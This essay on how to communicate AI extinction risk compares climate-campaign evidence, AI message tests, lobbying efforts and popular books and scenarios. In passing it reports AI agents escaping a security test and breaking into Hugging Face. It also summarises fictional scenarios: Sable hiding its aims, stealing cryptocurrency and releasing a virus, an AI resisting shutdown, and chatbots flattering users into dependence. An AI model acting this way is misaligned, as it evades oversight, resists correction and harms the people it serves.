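According to another article in The Conversation, the impact of documentaries about big issues commonly fades, but *Blackfish*, a 2013 film about captive orcas, was an exception. *Blackfish* had a much narrower target. Its viewers could pressure one company, SeaWorld, by not buying tickets, and in 2016 SeaWorld stopped breeding orcas.

### Fearful and hopeful messages

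Many climate campaigners concluded that fear was the wrong tool. They often cite *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), which reports two studies of how people respond to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening ones got attention but were generally poor at making people feel personally involved. Images connected with everyday life did better. This fits the model of fear appeals in which people shown a threat without a remedy manage their fear rather than the threat, but the studies measured how engaged people felt rather than what they did afterwards.

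Other experiments favour hope under some conditions. Howell describes one by Morton and colleagues in which a positive message combined with greater uncertainty about the outcome made people more willing to act than a negative one did. This result is worth testing for AI, because anyone who describes the danger honestly must admit a lot of uncertainty.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), is the largest comparison of messages. They asked behavioural scientists for ideas, chose eleven, and randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of them or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One group read "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. Another wrote to a child they were close to about what they were doing now to limit the damage, in a letter to be opened in the future. A third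 received a message that made climate change feel closer in time and place.

Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies to address it. They also said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious exercise, picking out certain numbers from a long list. The researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page they finished.

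Of the eleven messages, the gloomy one increased people's willingness to share the most, by 12.1%, but it reduced the number of trees they planted. None of the other messages increased tree planting, and several reduced it. Effects on opinion were small. The message about closeness raised belief the most, by 2.3%, and the letter raised support for policy by 2.6%. Among people who doubted climate change, the gloomy message increased willingness to share but reduced support for policy.

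A campaigner who chose among these messages by how often people shared them would have picked the gloomy one and ended up with fewer trees. It is less clear why it reduced planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of consequences may make planting a single tree seem pointless. But the messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, so participants may have lost patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five messages increased planting, but the gloomy one did not.

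In a linked exercise, academics and members of the public predicted the results for American participants. The academics were better at predicting the effects on belief and policy support, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than a simple rule such as assuming no effect.

A newer tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), had more encouraging results for some messages. But carbon-footprint calculators, one of the most popular approaches, did not change what people did. The oil company BP first promoted them, and the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund later took them up.

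### Telling people that experts agree

Consensus messaging means telling people how many experts agree. In climate campaigns the usual figure is 97%, the share of climate scientists who think humans are warming the planet. Much of the public thinks the share is lower. Lowe and colleagues cite research that partly attributes this to American newspapers, which gave equal weight to both sides and so made a few dissenters look like half the field.

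The psychologist Sander van der Linden and others argue that this mistake is worth correcting because perceived agreement is a "gateway" belief: people who learn that scientists agree become more convinced, then more worried, and then more supportive of action. In 2024, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested the message that scientists agree on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It corrected people's estimates of the agreement by nearly half a standard deviation, but changed their own beliefs by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no further difference.

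Vlasceanu and colleagues also tested a consensus message, which van der Linden reviewed. They report that it raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. But their Romanian sample was 411 people divided among twelve groups, so only about 35 Romanians would have seen the message. With a group that small, chance alone could produce differences of this size.

Critics such as Dan Kahan of Yale Law School object that Americans had heard about the consensus for years without the gap between the parties closing. Kahan thinks people's position on climate has become a sign of which side they belong to, so another statement about what scientists think sounds partisan to them. Others have suggested that publicity about the science does harm. EPOnline's *Study* (2008) reports on an American survey in which better-informed people felt less personally responsible for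 global warming. But the survey measured people's views at only one point in time, so it cannot show that the information caused the feeling. In a British experiment described in The Conversation, people who watched clips from *An Inconvenient Truth* felt more able and more motivated to act.

Climate campaigns can say that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming, but AI campaigns have no comparable consensus to cite. In the AI Impacts survey of researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Using the 5% figure, a campaigner can truthfully say that half of these researchers put the risk at 5% or more, and an opponent can truthfully say that half put it at 5% or less. Trippenbach and colleagues write both that leading experts support the case for existential risk and that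 experts consider catastrophe unlikely. Both can be true, since an unlikely catastrophe can still be a serious risk, but they are hard to combine in one slogan.

AI campaigners instead have the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Its signatures show that many well-informed people take the risk seriously. They don't show what proportion of the field signed, so the statement can't correct a mistaken belief about how much experts agree.

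### Partisan messengers and organised doubt

Gore had been the Democratic candidate for president in 2000. In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, two years after his film, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

The division started before the film. Gallup found that concern about warming fell from 40% in 2000 to 33% soon after George W. Bush became president the following year, and Republicans accounted for most of the drop. Gallup suggests that they may have followed Bush, who was sceptical. Few people can check climate science for themselves, so many rely on politicians they trust. When a famous partisan takes up a cause, that gives supporters a reason to adopt it and opponents a reason to be suspicious.

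It is unclear how much Gore contributed to the division. Matthew Nisbet, who wrote the *Climate Shift* report, argues on Big Think that commentators concentrate on conservative denial and overlook other influences, including the economy and cues from partisan figures such as Gore. Jacobsen's data offer some evidence against Gore having had a divisive effect, since the film increased offset purchases at least as much in conservative areas as elsewhere. The effect may have been stronger there, though the difference could be due to chance. But the buyers in those areas could have been local Democrats.

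Fossil fuel companies had meanwhile worked to keep the public unsure about climate change. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined success as getting average citizens to recognise "uncertainties in climate science". The plan did not require proof that the climate was stable. An industry lobby, the Global Climate Coalition, campaigned against the Kyoto treaty on emissions. According to State Department briefing notes from 2001, President Bush rejected the treaty partly because of input from the coalition's members.

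Doubt may also be easier to spread than alarm. In an experiment described in *The Psychologist*, Tobias Greitemeyer of the University of Innsbruck showed 97 students the first fifteen minutes of a film. *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, which denies that humans are causing global warming, influenced attitudes more than a film about the flooding that warming could bring. But *Swindle* is a documentary and the flooding film is a story set in the future, so the students may have responded to the format.

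Public belief in global warming can fall quickly. Smith and Leiserowitz report that between 2008 and 2010 the share of Americans who thought it was happening dropped by 14 percentage points, and the share who worried about it dropped by 13. The same period included a deep recession, a scandal over climate scientists' stolen emails and a fight in Congress over a climate bill, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributed.

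### What carries over to AI

The effects of any warning probably fade, so the weeks around the release of a film or book matter most. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart counted visits to six websites about global warming in spring 2004 and found that traffic rose from ten days before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* until nineteen days after it. Some organisations put up their pages about the film only on the day it opened and missed the first week of interest. A group that wants to use a film about AI should have its website and its request ready well before the premiere.

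A call to action is harder to design for AI risk than for climate change. Climate campaigners could suggest something to do at home, and the closing credits of *An Inconvenient Truth* told viewers to change a light bulb and check their tyres. Nobody can reduce the risk from superintelligence that way, so campaigners have to ask for political action. The climate experiments offer little evidence on how to do this. Buying an offset and planting a tree are private acts, and Vlasceanu and colleagues list activism and civic participation among the things that future studies should measure.

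Climate harm is also gradual, and scientists have measured it for decades. Campaigners can point to temperature records, and each heatwave or flood gives them a new reason to raise the subject. Human extinction from AI would be a single event that has not happened and would leave nobody to learn from it. The Norwich result is especially relevant to AI because a spectacular film about AI takeover could leave its audience more nervous but also surer that the whole thing is science fiction.

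Americans divided by party over the climate despite decades of measurements, and climate campaigners largely lost the ability to choose messengers whom both parties trust. Opinion on AI has not split that way so far, so AI campaigners can still choose such messengers.

Cutting emissions takes decades of steady public support, so an effect that disappears in two months is of little use. But a campaign for an AI law might need the public's attention only for the weeks before a vote, so a short burst of concern could be enough.

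## Choosing the message: extinction or nearer harms

People who want laws against the worst risks from AI disagree about what to tell the public first. MIRI and ControlAI talk about extinction because that is what worries them. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI and advises campaigns, recommends talking about jobs and children because it expects more people to act on those issues. The two sides disagree partly about psychology, which experiments can test, and partly about which laws would be enough.

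### The case for saying it plainly

MIRI wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its 2024 communications strategy gives three reasons for saying so bluntly. The first is that many other organisations already soften their message in public while their staff privately agree with MIRI. The second is that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. The third is that legislators normally compromise, so MIRI expects them to pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death, "including their children".

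In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatens extinction. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz talked about AI regulation as slowing an industry that competes with China, and concluded that they had never understood the danger. Soares says that someone who expects everybody to die but asks for annual reports sounds "fishy". One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

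ControlAI has warned British lawmakers bluntly about the risk of extinction. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), by the originator of its lobbying plan, divides the work into getting attention, informing people, persuading them and getting them to act. It calls persuasion the easiest step, because people already care about staying alive and most lawmakers had never heard of the risk. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public also has a "massive awareness gap". By early 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign for binding regulation.

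One reader of that essay was unimpressed because only 35 of the 112 sat in the 650-member House of Commons, and only one of the five the reader looked up had spoken publicly about superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that eleven MPs later sponsored an amendment that would give the government legal powers over catastrophic AI risk. The signatures show that some politicians will listen to talk of extinction, contrary to a common belief. But a politician risks little by signing a statement, so the signatures are weak evidence that the same people would vote to restrain a major industry.

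### The case for starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues also want governments to prevent catastrophe, but they think the extinction message has been tried for long enough, since three years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement. Meanwhile, their June 2025 survey in five countries found that 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI.

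Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people see AI as another part of a system that already makes their lives harder. A later Swedish survey that Futurion made with Seismic, *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse", 2026), is consistent with this.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that nearer harms can lead to rules that cover the larger ones. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to laws on safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into environmental policy in a similar way. They admit that this might not happen with AI. Legislators could stop at age limits and parental controls, which would calm the public without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

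Even if it did happen, none of those rules would stop a company from building superintelligence. A campaigner who thinks testing and audits would be enough can reasonably start with harms to children, but one who wants a halt has to explain at some point why ordinary safety rules aren't enough. A message about jobs doesn't include that explanation.

### Three psychological arguments

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why people resist talk of extinction: they avoid thinking about death, they misjudge exponential growth, and they have no personal experience to connect it with. The researchers draw all three from work on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has directly shown that these reasons apply to AI.

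The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss whatever reminded them. On this view, a sentence like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention and is then rejected. The paper's own evidence makes that doubtful. In its message test, weapons of mass destruction scored better than extinction, although both are about mass death, and its best example of a story that moves people is a teenager's suicide. Tannenbaum and colleagues also did not find that fear appeals backfire. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons people gave for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement. The most common, which 36% of them mentioned, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. That reason is about priorities rather than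 death, although people may not notice when they are avoiding a subject.

Exponential growth misleads people. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, and most people guess far too low, even if they are well educated and know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes it hard to believe in an AI that speeds up its own development. An experiment in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* suggests that giving a date instead of describing a curve may not help. In March 2024, researchers told three groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. If the same is true of extinction, people's failure to see how close the danger is can't be the main obstacle. The result also casts doubt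 on the idea that a warning about jobs will easily alarm people.

The argument about personal experience starts from the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but much of the worry about AI is not personal. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 people and found that they were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, where 35% had high concern and 36% had low concern. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found that a gloomy forecast about employment made people want politicians to intervene without making them think their own jobs were in more danger. An unfamiliar risk may still need a concrete example, but it doesn't have to come from the listener's own life.

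### The October 2025 message test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 people across the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages of similar length, three for each of six themes. Fifteen times, each person saw four of the messages, picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

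This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time tend to give most of them high marks, whereas MaxDiff forces them to choose. It also produces a lot of data from a modest sample:

1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages = 63,780 showings

63,780 showings ÷ 18 messages ≈ 3,543 showings per message

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its worst votes from its best votes:

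score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose a message appeared 3,543 times, and people chose it as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 500 times. Its score would be (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,543, or about 0.20, on a scale from −1 to +1. Every question produces one best vote and one worst vote, so the scores of all eighteen messages average about zero. A message with a negative score did worse than the others in the set, but it might still be persuasive.

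| Theme | Overall result | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the least variation between its messages | Strong among women and people aged 65 and over; second choice of people without children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Middling | Strong among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | Low | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
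| Mental health | Low, largely because of one message | Stronger among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24; last or second-last in most groups |

The abstract's claim that existential risk came last "across all demographics" overstates these results. But existential risk did badly almost everywhere, and with about 3,500 showings per message, chance would move a score by only a few hundredths. The wording is a larger source of uncertainty, because only three messages represent each theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered its theme's average, which was zero without it. Seismic and its partners also wrote the extinction messages, and MIRI might have written better ones.

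The test ranked messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them changed a belief or led anyone to act. Respondents had to guess what would move them, and such guesses can be unreliable, as Howell's film audience showed. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Children may therefore be a better campaign theme, despite the lower score. The results also favour the kind of campaign that Seismic advises on.

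### Two audiences for nearer harms

Seismic also looked for people who would be easy to mobilise. In the five-country survey, respondents placed themselves between pairs of opposite statements on fifteen subjects. The analysts combined overlapping answers into fewer scales, then used a clustering program to sort people with similar views into twenty groups. Five groups were both concerned about AI and in the habit of taking political action, and Trippenbach and colleagues focus on two of them.

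One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites," includes an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries. Most have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones. They use AI eagerly, but are twice as likely as average to say that it could soon do almost everything in their job. They also join protests far more often than most people.

World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million people, are richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and follow television news. They think their own jobs are fairly safe but worry about future generations, and 60% want more regulation of AI, the highest share of any group. More of them worry about AI making decisions in war (57%) than about AI replacing relationships (49%). That makes them a more promising audience for messages about large-scale risks than the paper's general advice implies.

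Because Seismic selected these groups partly for their habit of taking action, their willingness to act is little evidence of how well any message works. The paper doesn't report how the eighteen messages performed with either group.

### Other tests of AI messages

Other research also finds that jobs come to mind first. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), 330 Americans described their fears about AI in their own words. They mentioned job losses 144 times and loss of control over AI 49 times. Loss of control was still the fourth most common of twelve fears, which means many people think of it without a campaigner raising it.

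In October and November 2024, Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation or to read nothing. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64%. An optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points, and a balanced one raised it by 4.0.

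The researchers had also written real petitions on the website Change.org. The pessimistic statement did not make people significantly more willing to sign one, and the optimistic and balanced statements made them about three points less willing. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only around 3% did. Some of that gap arose because the survey company made the researchers put the link at the end, but it still shows that stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effect on policy views had disappeared. In the meantime, the United States had held an election and the German government had collapsed. The experiment shows that a message on Seismic's strongest theme can change opinion briefly without moving people to act, but it included no message about extinction,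 so it can't be used to compare the two themes.

Evidence that extinction messages work is weaker. Wilson gave people a three-minute article about superintelligence, based on Ajeya Cotra's analogy about a young business person. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% more supportive of federal regulation. This was a pilot study that relied on people's own reports of change, and participants could easily guess what the researcher hoped to hear. Larger experiments with 10,800 people, described by Neuroscience News, compared headlines about catastrophic and immediate risks, but their aim was to test whether one distracts from the other.

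The most useful recent test combined both kinds of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, who turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a script. The script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with six policies. In the first round, its evidence for catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

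Between the rounds, it emerged that OpenAI agents had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risk no longer struck them as scaremongering. The incident had not affected them personally, which is further evidence that a threat can be convincing without being personal. However, focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not fully explain the change in reaction.

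In the first round, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, but not a ban on superintelligence. This is good evidence for Seismic's claim that nearer harms are enough to win support for general safety rules.

### Words that outsiders understand

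People in AI safety talk about AGI (artificial general intelligence), ASI (artificial superintelligence), x-risk (existential risk) and recursive self-improvement. According to *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, most lawmakers whom ControlAI met had not heard of AGI, ASI or recursive self-improvement. Spelling out the abbreviations helps only a little, because the ideas are new too. *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout that calls on Congress to act, defines superintelligence on first use as AI that "significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Most people would find "smarter than people at almost everything" easier to follow.

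García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* draws on meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Scenarios such as an AI "escaping containment" can seem abrupt to an unprepared listener, and a policy adviser has too little authority to make them believable. García Martínez instead recommends opening with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, then showing who signed it and explaining who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. This worked well enough in ControlAI's meetings, but Engagious' first round suggests that the company chiefs who signed may not impress conservatives.

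"Alignment" is another word that needs replacing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug reduces the argument to two steps: people may create AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. The same post criticises experts who tell audiences that the risk is nothing like *Terminator*, usually on the grounds that real AI would not hate anyone. Skynet, the film's AI, attacks because people try to switch it off, not because it hates them. This is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to remove whatever could stop it. Experts confuse audiences when they deny the resemblance and then describe machines wiping out humanity.

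The dial tests support this advice. Engagious' second script admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Participants responded by naming *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and they found the risk more plausible than the first groups had. Science fiction comparisons seem to do less harm when the speaker makes them first and can point to a real event.

Campaigners take a bigger risk when they argue that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake. A reader of Soares's essay pointed out that people hear this argument about many things and have learned to ignore it. Soares replied that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is really small, and he prefers to say "I'm not talking about a tiny risk."

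Policies also need concrete names. Conservatives in the dial tests accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", which made them think of bureaucrats. The phrase "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because users did not think it was happening to them. "AI is dehumanizing" did much better.

### Leading with a lesser worry

A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs can mislead people without saying anything false, because listeners will assume jobs are the reason for the campaign. Soares gives the example of someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger but tells a politician that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make biological weapons. Someone who mainly feared terrorists could say the same thing honestly.

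ControlAI has faced this accusation over a campaign against deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings made with AI, which it ran before it concentrated on superintelligence. A critic named Habryka, in the discussion below *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, called the campaign's web page misleading, said it used cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that the real purpose was to slow AI down. The essay's author denied misleading anyone and pointed to a longer report with the full arguments. Habryka also argued that if AI posed no risk of extinction, regulating it strictly because of deepfakes would do more harm than good. This suggests that campaigners can argue for a measure on its own merits if they would still want it in a world where AI could never threaten humanity, but that otherwise the reason they give the public isn't their own.

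Trippenbach and colleagues say openly in their paper that one purpose of talking about jobs and children is to reduce catastrophic risks. But few people who see a campaign video will read the paper, and opponents can quote it.

A blunt warning can also be dishonest if it overstates what the speaker believes. One reader of MIRI's strategy said that several people there appear to put the chance of extinction above 80% unless the world pauses, while the reader put it below 20%. If that reader repeated MIRI's slogans, it would be as misleading as MIRI talking only about jobs. Another person, who disagrees with Soares on much else, suggested that people in this position say there is a real way that AI could cause an existential catastrophe and that society should do more about it.

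A speaker can honestly start with a nearer harm if they raise their main worry in the same conversation. Engagious' script started with jobs and moved to catastrophe before any request. Soares suggests that campaigners tell a senator what they believe and offer to explain why. They can then work with the senator wherever their interests overlap, even if the senator doesn't agree about extinction.

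## Writing books and long essays

A campaigner can state the extinction warning in one sentence, but explaining why anyone believes it takes much longer. Since 2000, people worried about AI have done most of that explaining in books and long essays. Far fewer people read these than watch a popular video, but their readers have included founders of AI companies and a US vice-president. A new book also gives journalists a reason to interview its authors. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* mentions a cynical view that a book is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz" that fixes about a paragraph of text in the public's mind.

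### From *Wired* to *Time*

In April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy addressed people who built technology and were mostly optimistic about it. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differed from nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. The essay started a long argument among technologists, partly because critics could not dismiss Joy as ignorant of computers. But he was asking whole professions for restraint, and no lasting campaign followed.

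Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) for academics and other readers willing to follow a dense argument. He reasoned that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, and that a system with bad goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to pursue them openly. In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Many more people probably learned of Bostrom's ideas through remarks like that than through the book.

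Tim Urban then rewrote much of the argument for people who don't read academic books. In January 2015 he published two long essays on his blog, *Wait But Why*, illustrated with stick figures. He drew intelligence as a staircase, with chickens and apes a few steps below humans, and asked readers to imagine a machine far higher up. The essays were free and reached both casual readers and people in the technology industry. Ten years later, Urban helped promote MIRI's book. He was one of the first to endorse it, and MIRI offered people who preordered it an online conversation between him and Nate Soares.

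Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a team that secretly builds a powerful AI and uses it to take over the world. He then described a dozen possible futures, some of them pleasant, and asked readers which they would choose. Barack Obama listed the book among his favourites of 2018. Stuart Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) partly for fellow AI researchers. He compared them to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and blamed the danger on the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. He proposed instead a machine that is unsure what people want and therefore has a reason to let them switch it off. Most books about AI risk offer no technical remedy this specific. The BBC invited Russell to give its 2021 Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual radio series.

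In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote about every kind of existential risk, for general readers and for people deciding where to donate or work. He estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, compared with one in a thousand for nuclear war. The numbers were his own judgements rather than calculations, but readers could see how worried he was about AI by comparing it with familiar dangers.

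Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a broader audience with a single article, which *Time* published on its website in March 2023, a week after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He said a pause was not enough and governments should shut down large-scale AI development everywhere, even if that meant destroying an illegal data centre by air strike. A reporter asked about the article at the White House press briefing the next day. Opponents have quoted the line about air strikes ever since.

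Publishers rarely release sales figures, and page views do not show who finished a long essay. For most of these works, the best evidence of reach is who recommended or responded to them. This evidence favours works with famous readers and misses ones that influenced many people quietly. Alexander says that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel about clear thinking, had hundreds of thousands of readers, for example, and that he still meets MIT students who chose AI safety because of it but admit that only in private.

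### Arguments, parables and scenarios

A step-by-step argument lets readers find the exact point at which they disagree. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI risk for Open Philanthropy is the clearest example. Carlsmith broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them. The claims were that people can build advanced AI agents by then (65%), that they have strong incentives to do so (80%), that safe agents are much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones (40%), that some unsafe ones seek power in harmful ways (65%), that this grows until humanity permanently loses control (40%), and that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe (95%):

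0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small disagreements about each step can change the result a lot, and a reader who gives all six claims 90% gets 53%. This format suits readers who enjoy checking arguments, but it is slow, and anyone who rejects one step can stop there. Sceptics can also use it, and Alexander describes people who multiply the chances of several delays until the danger seems a century away. He thinks it is hard, though, to get the chance of the full nightmare scenario in the next decade below 5% or 10%.

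Readers can follow parables and analogies without technical knowledge. In one parable from the MIRI book, which Alexander quotes, gods play a game with the species they have created. The god of the apes announces that he is about to win, and the others object that apes have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god cannot see where in its body an ape would make rocket fuel. The reader knows that apes did reach the moon, and is meant to conclude that a more intelligent opponent wins in ways the losers cannot imagine.

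The book's central analogy is between evolution and training an AI. Evolution selected people for having children, yet many people use contraception or become monks, so training an AI to be helpful might likewise produce one that wants something quite different. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users talking. In one version, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat. In another, it prefers artificial conversation partners and kills everyone.

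An analogy can make a possibility easy to grasp without showing that it is likely, and a critic can often find a way in which it does not fit. Collier points out that people train today's AI systems on human writing. The harm those systems have done to users so far has had familiar motives, such as keeping people using a chatbot by flattering them into dependence.

A scenario shows how one event might lead to the next, so it can answer the common question of how a computer program could kill anyone. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely, even if the story feels more convincing than any single step. If five steps are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is only about 33%.

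The MIRI book also includes a scenario, in which a company tests an AI called Sable for sixteen hours and Sable works out how to pass its hidden aims into the public version. Copies of Sable then steal cryptocurrency, recruit people who think the AI is their boyfriend, and release a virus that causes cancer. Governments respond by giving AI more computing power to search for cures. Alexander says that each twist gives readers another chance to decide the story is crazy, and he compares it unfavourably with a rival scenario that he worked on. No published experiment seems to have compared the three formats on similar readers, so advice about which works best comes mainly from writers judging their own and one another's work.

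### "AI 2027"

The rival scenario was "AI 2027", which a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project put online in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. In 2021 he had written a forecast of the next five years of AI that turned out more accurate than most, which gave people a reason to take the new one seriously.

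The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking at each point what would probably happen next. They threw away the first full version and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments and companies, and collected comments from more than a hundred readers. They explained their forecasts of computing power, research speed, security and AI goals in separate reports. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it easier to read.

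In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models. By autumn 2027 the company's newest system is doing research faster than the staff can follow, and they find signs that it is working against them. The story then has two endings. In one, the company carries on for fear of losing to China, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

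Scott Alexander calls AI 2027 a boring story, and means that as praise. In the story, people give the AI control of the economy because doing so makes business sense, so the AI has little need for daring escapes. AI 2027 was also easy to discuss in Washington, because it is about export controls, spying and competition with China. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

The date in the title of *AI 2027* has caused the most trouble. It was the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, though he already thought there was an even chance that the main events would happen after 2028. Both views can be true. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year a lower one, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that the events happen in another year or not at all. Few people who see only the title will distinguish between the most likely year and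 a confident prediction.

Critics also found problems in the model behind the date. The authors had measured progress by the length of task that an AI can complete, and one version of their forecast assumed that each doubling of that length would take 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist who writes as titotal pointed out what this implies. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for an unlimited number of doublings is:

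T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling takes five months, AI can complete tasks of any length within fifty months, however short the tasks it starts with. An early date therefore came partly from the shape of the curve the authors chose rather than from the data. They accepted some of the criticism and changed the model. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress looked somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030. In a new model the next month, full automation of coding came several years later than in the old one, though the authors moved some of their dates earlier again in spring 2026.

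Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but newspapers reported the delay as a postponement of the apocalypse. A missed date can be held against later warnings for decades. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not come, and people who doubt environmental warnings still bring it up. A forum post from June 2025, titled "Consider chilling out in 2028", proposed that people who worry about AI seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the world still felt much the same by then.

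Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by giving no date. One MIRI employee compares their position to watching someone play Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human, where it is easy to predict the winner even though the moves are hard to predict. Leaving out the date protects them from an embarrassing miss, but no amount of waiting can prove them wrong, which gives a sceptic little reason to trust them. A writer who wants the advantages of a scenario without the risk could leave the year out of the title and print the range of dates beside the story.

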